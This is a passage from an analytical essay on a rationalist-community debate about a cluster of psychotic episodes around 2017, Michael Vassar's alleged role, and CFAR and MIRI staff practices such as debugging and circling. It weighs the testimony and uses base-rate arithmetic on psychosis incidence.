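After talking to Vassar, Alexander edited his comment to say they agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017, all in the same part of the rationalist social network. That part included many trans women, many mathematically minded people and some people whom Vassar had influenced, although Vassar may not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that other people spread. Vassar denied this and intended to give him a fuller explanation later.

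This is much weaker than the original claim that Vassar and his friends set out to "jailbreak" people. Alexander added the edit at the end of a long comment, and one reader warned him that people who had already read the comment would miss it. Many of the votes for his comment may therefore have been for claims he later qualified.

### How surprising the cluster was

Even a healthy community will have some cases of psychosis. If 30 in every 100,000 people have a first episode each year, roughly the rate epidemiologists find in general populations, the expected number in a circle of 500 people over three years would be 0.45 (500 × 3 × 0.0003). Four people in this debate described their own psychoses. If cases occur independently, the chance of four or more in such a circle over that period is about 1 in 800.

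That seems to rule out coincidence, but the result depends heavily on the assumed normal rate and the size of the circle. Taylor's circle had many young adults and drug users, so its normal rate could be higher. It also has no boundary, so 500 is only a guess at its size.

| Assumed size of circle | First episodes per 100,000 a year | Expected cases in three years | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
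| 500 | 30 | 0.45 | about 1 in 800 |
| 500 | 90 | 1.35 | about 1 in 20 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 1.8 | about 1 in 9 |

Another problem is that people noticed this circle because of its cases, rather than choosing it in advance and then counting them. Among 1,000 similar circles, each with a 1 in 800 chance of such a cluster, about one would have it by luck, and people would write about that one. Any further cases that Taylor knew of, however, would make luck less likely. The arithmetic is consistent with a common cause, whether Vassar or MIRI, but cannot establish one.

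Alexander told Davis that conversations with Vassar ended in breakdown at a "very high rate". Nobody in the debate knew the rate, because nobody had counted everyone who talked with Vassar at length, including the many who stayed well, and compared them with similar people who had not talked with him at length.

### Whom Vassar sought out

Davis suspected that any link between knowing Vassar and becoming ill came mostly from Vassar's choice of friends. Vassar had once told him that he looked for people high in "psychoticism", the psychologist Hans Eysenck's term for a personality trait that covers nonconformity, impulsiveness and hostility. Eysenck thought the trait also reflected a vulnerability to psychosis. If Vassar befriended such people, more of his friends than usual would become psychotic even if he had no effect on them.

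One commenter found this more damning than reassuring, since it suggested that Vassar sought out fragile people and then pushed them. Davis replied that everyone looks for the listeners most likely to understand them, and pointed out that rationalists had spent $28,000 giving Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel to winners of mathematics contests. Another commenter objected that mathematical skill helps people judge arguments in general, whereas psychoticism may only make them more willing to accept a particular kind of argument.

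Davis's point makes the cluster weaker evidence of Vassar's influence, but it makes drug recommendations from Vassar more worrying, because psychedelics are riskier for people already prone to psychosis. Alexander's fallback position was that Vassar is "very good at spotting people right on the verge of psychosis" and then suggests drugs. Davis advised people to hear Vassar out but not to take the drugs, so he and Alexander agreed on the practical question of drug use.

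### Whether talking can do this

Some readers had congratulated the rationalists on being saner than Leverage, where people feared that others could plant harmful things in their minds. Taylor noted that people in the same thread were saying Vassar could cause psychosis through conversation. She argued that the case against Vassar is a witch hunt if people have little power to derange each other by talking, especially where he barely knew the person who fell ill. If they do have that power, she said, Leverage's fears were partly reasonable and the subject deserves serious study.

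Alexander admitted that this was awkward. He preferred to assume that adults can use reason to judge what they hear, but thought that anyone who believes in cults already accepts exceptions. He saw his claim as closer to believing in cults than to believing in Leverage's demonic energies. He conceded that he was being somewhat inconsistent, but said he would rather do that than make his views consistent too early and get something wrong.

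Another commenter suggested that 99.99% of people might be harmless in this respect and 0.01% not, so one could sensibly worry about Vassar and still dismiss most such fears. Taylor replied that there must be some reason the 0.01% differ, that this reason would be worth understanding, and that some of those people might have been at Leverage.

The commenter's reply removes the contradiction but makes the charge harder to prove. If one person in 10,000 has this power, then evidence that is 100 times more likely if Vassar has it than if he doesn't raises the chance that he does to only about 1%. Anyone who defends the charge by saying the power is rare therefore needs very good evidence about Vassar in particular, and a cluster of uncertain size is not enough.

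Alexander could be right even if Vassar has no rare power, since ordinary persuasion, psychedelics and lost sleep could together harm someone who was already vulnerable. Neither side of Taylor's dilemma quite covers that possibility. One commenter who had talked to Vassar suggested how the persuasion might work. Many rationalists think of themselves as good people because they work on AI alignment or effective altruism. Vassar argues forcefully that much of this work is not what people say it is, and anyone he convinces may conclude that they are evil, as several of those who became ill did. On this account, his arguments would do the most damage to people who already believed that the fate of the world depended on their work, a belief Taylor says she took from MIRI.

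## What CFAR staff disputed and what they confirmed

Taylor's complaints about CFAR mostly concerned debugging, the community's word for conversations in which one person helps another find and change mental habits. She said people at CFAR mixed debugging with office politics, and that leaders debugged others without being debugged themselves. She also described a plan to remake people.

A former CFAR employee, commenting on Taylor's post under the pseudonym PhoenixFriend, made more serious allegations. Several colleagues answered them point by point. Anna Salamon, who had led CFAR, accepted more of the allegations than the others did.

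### PhoenixFriend's account

According to PhoenixFriend, junior staff could hardly avoid debugging sessions with Salamon and other leaders, though the leaders could easily opt out. Salamon supposedly described her method as "implanting an engine of desperation". CFAR also required staff to join in circling, a group practice in which people talk openly about what is happening between them in the moment. PhoenixFriend said this made junior staff emotionally vulnerable to leaders who may not have had their interests at heart, and that it became hard for staff to keep their minds private and intact.

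PhoenixFriend also alleged that psychedelic use was common among CFAR's leaders and that others imitated them. PhoenixFriend claimed that at least four people who had worked "in some capacity" with the CFAR/MIRI team had psychotic episodes without having listened to Michael Vassar's ideas about a corrupt society. If so, Vassar's influence does not explain those cases.

### What colleagues remembered

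Eli Tyre, who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020, knew of no current or former staff member who had had a psychotic episode. Duncan Sabien, who worked there from October 2015 to October 2018 and ran the main workshops for about two of those years, could not think of anyone he had worked with for more than 20 hours who fitted the description. But CFAR regularly used five or ten volunteers at a workshop, and he thought "in some capacity" might cover as many as 500 people. Their accounts of the staff are therefore compatible with PhoenixFriend being right about the wider group.

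Salamon later mentioned a peripheral staff member from CFAR's early years who had left for a mental institution. She thought debugging and the way CFAR ran job trials had plausibly contributed, along with causes that predated the job. She did not say the person was psychotic.

Most of the testimony goes against PhoenixFriend's claim about psychedelics. Tyre said that neither Salamon nor either of the executive directors had ever told him they had taken any, so he could not see how the habit would have spread by imitation. He remembered Salamon calling the drugs destabilising, and a rule against discussing them with workshop participants. Sabien and another full-time employee gave similar accounts. But a guest instructor who had spent time around CFAR in 2014 and 2015 said that what they saw or heard then confirmed the claim. The rule makes it unlikely that CFAR encouraged drug use as an organisation,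 but it is weak evidence about what leaders did in private.

Tyre objected strongly to the phrase "rank-and-file". He wrote that CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 people, and that whoever led a project directed the others on it. He said he could easily refuse debugging, mostly sought it out himself, and sometimes debugged Salamon. He estimated that he and Salamon had a deep conversation about once every four months. But he admitted that early on he had been too willing to change direction at her suggestion.

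Another former staff member, who posts as Unreal, remembered an uncomfortable gap between the official equality and the actual hierarchy. People who saw themselves as victims, including Unreal, tended to be at the bottom. Unreal admired Tyre and Sabien for treating everyone as a peer, which may also be why neither noticed much of a hierarchy.

Sabien acknowledged that he might have missed things, since he had a fairly secure position and described himself as socially oblivious. When another commenter suggested that people hide bad behaviour from those likely to object, he said this had happened to him with Brent Dill, a CFAR volunteer whose conduct became a scandal in 2018. Dill hardly ever misbehaved in front of Sabien, and others assumed that Sabien already knew.

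Sabien confirmed almost all of the complaint about circling. He wrote that the staff had built up enough trust to discuss very intimate subjects, and that CFAR then added several new people to the group without preparation and expected everyone to be just as open. He boycotted the sessions for several months until someone told him they were part of the job. He also found it believable that junior staff at CFAR parties could not tell whether they were socialising or being judged.

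Sabien rejected other claims. PhoenixFriend had written that leaders practised "narrativemancy", casting colleagues as characters in a fairy tale or myth and using the story to control them. Sabien called this "outright false", though he allowed that it might have happened without his seeing it. Salamon could recall one conversation that roughly fitted, and some repeated conflicts, but thought the claim mostly or almost entirely false as a description of CFAR. Sabien also did not recognise the claim that staff grew apart from friends and family outside CFAR, and said his own outside friendships had become stronger.

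### What Salamon admitted

Salamon said CFAR had "sort of forced" a lot of debugging on three or more staff members. That is a large number for such a small organisation, even allowing for turnover. These staff had not clearly complained, but debugging was visibly expected of them as part of their jobs or in regular meetings. She called this clearly wrong in hindsight and noted that ethical guidelines for therapists had long warned against it. She thought most staff had experienced little or none of this, and that it happened more in the early years, when CFAR was more centred on her.

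She was sure she had never spoken of "implanting an engine of desperation". She had talked about helping people notice a "quiet desperation" they already felt, a phrase Tyre also remembered. She had also led many people through exercises about human extinction, and they often reacted strongly as they took in that everyone might die.

She agreed that people deferred to her too much and explained how she had encouraged it. She would keep her opinion to herself, find out how the other person saw a question, and give evidence against one of their assumptions. When they adjusted their view, she did it again. Because she never laid out her reasoning, people had nothing to argue with and deferred to her, which she said she had wanted on some level.

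Taylor had written that she thought CFAR "pretty corrupt" in 2017. Salamon agreed with the word, and a member of CFAR's board asked her what she meant. Salamon replied that CFAR's actions fell far short of a sincere attempt to make people more rational. She wrote that nobody had embezzled anything, and guessed that well-informed observers would place CFAR in the less corrupt half of American nonprofits of similar size and age.

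She took much of the blame for this. She said she had told different employees different stories about how their work would help save the world, watched how they responded, and adjusted the stories. She had not said anything she believed was false, but she had chosen what to say more manipulatively than she let on, and had hoarded information to keep control of CFAR's plans. If she were founding CFAR again, her first change would be to share information widely among the staff.

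Salamon's admissions are among the stronger evidence in the debate, because people seldom invent such things about themselves. But they include few examples, as one frustrated reader complained, so it is hard to tell how far her conduct went beyond ordinary management. Salamon thought most organisations behave this way.

She also revised her reply to PhoenixFriend before publishing it. Her first draft focused on what she agreed with, and she added more of her disagreements after a colleague told her the draft would lead strangers to think CFAR had been worse than it was. She offered to give staff email addresses to any trusted person who would run an anonymous survey about debugging, which could have shown how typical PhoenixFriend's experience was.

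### One organisation or two

Sabien had worked at both MIRI and CFAR and disliked seeing people treat them as one. He called them "extremely different institutions" with very different internal cultures. A MIRI employee made the same objection to Taylor's second account, comparing it to describing experiences in Berkeley and Oakland together. The employee thought readers could trace nearly all of Taylor's experiences to one organisation or the other.

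A commenter replied that MIRI and CFAR had grown steadily closer and that CFAR was now about "60% a hiring ground for MIRI". Salamon answered that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was, partly because MIRI had abandoned the research she had been recruiting for. A former employee said that between 2015 and 2018 most of CFAR's work had little to do with recruiting for MIRI, though it ran some special programmes for that purpose and looked out for promising people at its ordinary workshops. By the same account, workshops for computer scientists interested in AI risk became one of CFAR's two or three most important activities from 2018 to 2020.

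MIRI paid the direct costs of these workshops and lent researchers to help run them. A staff member later described the workshops as part of an extended job interview. Circling took up about a quarter of the time, so staff might spend days in intimate conversation with someone and then quickly decide in a meeting that the person was not good enough. The staff member knew of nobody they had mistreated. Salamon came to think circling with job applicants had been a mistake, because something "pretty powerfully bad" can happen when people open up to someone they also need to please.

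Sabien's distinction holds for how each organisation was managed. The secrecy rules were MIRI's and the circling sessions were CFAR's. The distinction is less useful for describing the experiences of recruits, who could encounter both organisations at once. But recruitment was most intense after Taylor had left MIRI, so this overlap does little to explain her own case.

### The comparison with Leverage

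Salamon at first wrote that Taylor's post spoke for her. This frustrated Tyre, because they had recently compared CFAR with Leverage and agreed that Leverage was much worse. He asked her to say so publicly. By his estimate, superiors at Leverage had spent at least ten times as many hours debugging subordinates as those at CFAR, and the worst case he knew of at CFAR was less harmful than what Zoe Curzi described. He thought, however, that MIRI's story about its own work was more urgent than Leverage's because of MIRI's beliefs about AI.

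Another colleague listed further differences. As far as he knew, no leader of MIRI or CFAR had slept with a subordinate, and neither organisation had made staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Salamon agreed about the relationships and agreed that CFAR was much less controlling about what staff said. But she thought he understated how many people were affected by debugging and how bad it sometimes was. She knew of "real scarring" in people beyond the three she had counted.

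The colleague also said that CFAR had tried hard to describe its mistakes over Dill accurately. One critic accepted that the eventual account was candid but pointed out that it came about six months after CFAR's first statement. The critic said the first statement had left out things CFAR must already have known, such as Dill's previous work for CFAR.

Salamon conceded that an ordinary observer would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by life at MIRI or CFAR. She still thought that CFAR, and the average workplace, did more than a tenth as much damage as that team did to people's basic abilities, such as the ability to think for themselves. A commenter called this claim extreme and unsupported, and doubted that someone who had spent ten years around CFAR knew much about average workplaces. Her evidence was thin, consisting of general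 impressions of schools and offices, and recent conversations with a few people from Leverage who seemed all right to her.

Taylor had declined to rank the organisations because she wanted readers to examine the details of each. Salamon defended this choice, reading the post as a search for patterns common to many workplaces. But Taylor had also claimed that most of what was bad at Leverage happened around MIRI and CFAR too, and readers could hardly judge that claim without comparing how much of it happened in each place. Staff confirmed that CFAR had pressured some people into debugging and had required circling. Nobody with experience of CFAR described anything close to Leverage's psychology team, where, by Tyre's account, debugging took up much of a person's day.

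### What leaders did about mental-health crises

After about five years with few public activities, CFAR began offering workshops again. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), Salamon advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first. CFAR ran two workshops in late 2025 and early 2026, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced another for autumn 2026.

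Sabien warned people against attending. He wrote that some staff had put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests in the past, and that he did not trust them to look after vulnerable people. This was a much harsher judgement than his in 2021. He had had no contact with CFAR since 2019. Salamon denied that she or her colleagues had failed in their basic duty of care. Sabien declined to give details, so readers can only weigh his word against hers.

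Adele Lopez, another LessWrong user, took Salamon's caution as a sign of a wider problem. Lopez argued that a rationality workshop ought to make people better at telling what is real, so even occasional psychosis should cause alarm. The community attracts vulnerable people, but Lopez thought this was no excuse. Lopez wanted psychosis investigated the way a martial-arts school would investigate if its students kept tearing knee ligaments. The school would look for the cause and change its training, even if those students were prone to the injury. Another commenter objected that a public inquiry into someone's breakdown would invite strangers to scrutinize that person's life, and that the person could lose grants and jobs as a result.

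Salamon replied that she had spent at least 200 hours on the subject over 15 years. People used to contact her when someone in the community seemed manic or psychotic, and she helped organise care. CFAR screened applicants for instability, warned those it thought might be at some risk, and trained staff to spot early signs. At about a third of workshops, staff noticed someone who worried them and encouraged that person to sleep more or skip classes.

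Among about 1,800 people who had attended a workshop of at least four and a half days, she knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after a workshop. At a typical rate of 30 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year, 1,800 people would have about 0.02 in a fortnight (1,800 × 0.0003 ÷ 26). Two is about 100 times that. The comparison is rough, because her count includes mania and is not limited to first episodes. She also knew of one episode among people who had signed up but not yet attended, which suggests that applicants were more vulnerable than average. Even so, the figures fit her warning that workshops can trigger episodes in people already prone to them.

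She could easily list 11 cases in the wider Bay Area community. Five involved psychedelics or cannabis, three did not, and she was unsure about the rest. In a community of 3,000 people, the same typical rate would produce about nine first episodes in ten years (3,000 × 0.0003 × 10). Her list does not show that psychosis was unusually common, though she expected she had forgotten some cases and never heard of others.

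Around 2018, she mostly stopped looking out for the wider community. It had grown too large for her to follow, she had less energy for personal reasons, and some effective altruists were criticising her and CFAR over Dill. She also felt that Vassar had declared "memetic war" on her, and did not know how to deal with it.

Her public position on Vassar had changed several times. In February 2019 she wrote that she regretted encouraging people to listen to him, and others used her comment as a reason to exclude him. In November 2020 she withdrew any general condemnation of him, but noted that people he talked with still seemed to have psychotic episodes "surprisingly often". In August 2021, two months before Taylor's post, she apologised for her part in his "ostracism from the community", which she now considered unjust. She said that his criticism of her had probably influenced what she wrote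 and that she should have disclosed this. She did not take back her observation about psychotic episodes.

Lopez believed that CFAR's leaders had failed in a duty to the whole community, but admitted not knowing this, having largely withdrawn from the community. Salamon defended CFAR's precautions at its own events, but conceded that she had mostly not thought to ask whether CFAR's ideas affected how common psychosis was in the community, and that she could have looked into this earlier.

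She had already dropped "internal double crux" from the workshops. In this technique, which she had used in the exercises about extinction, a person lets conflicting parts of themselves argue until they agree. Several people's experiences led her to believe that it tended to make people less healthy, especially if they used it often. She thought the part that wanted to save the world could pretend to listen patiently to the others while learning how to overrule them.
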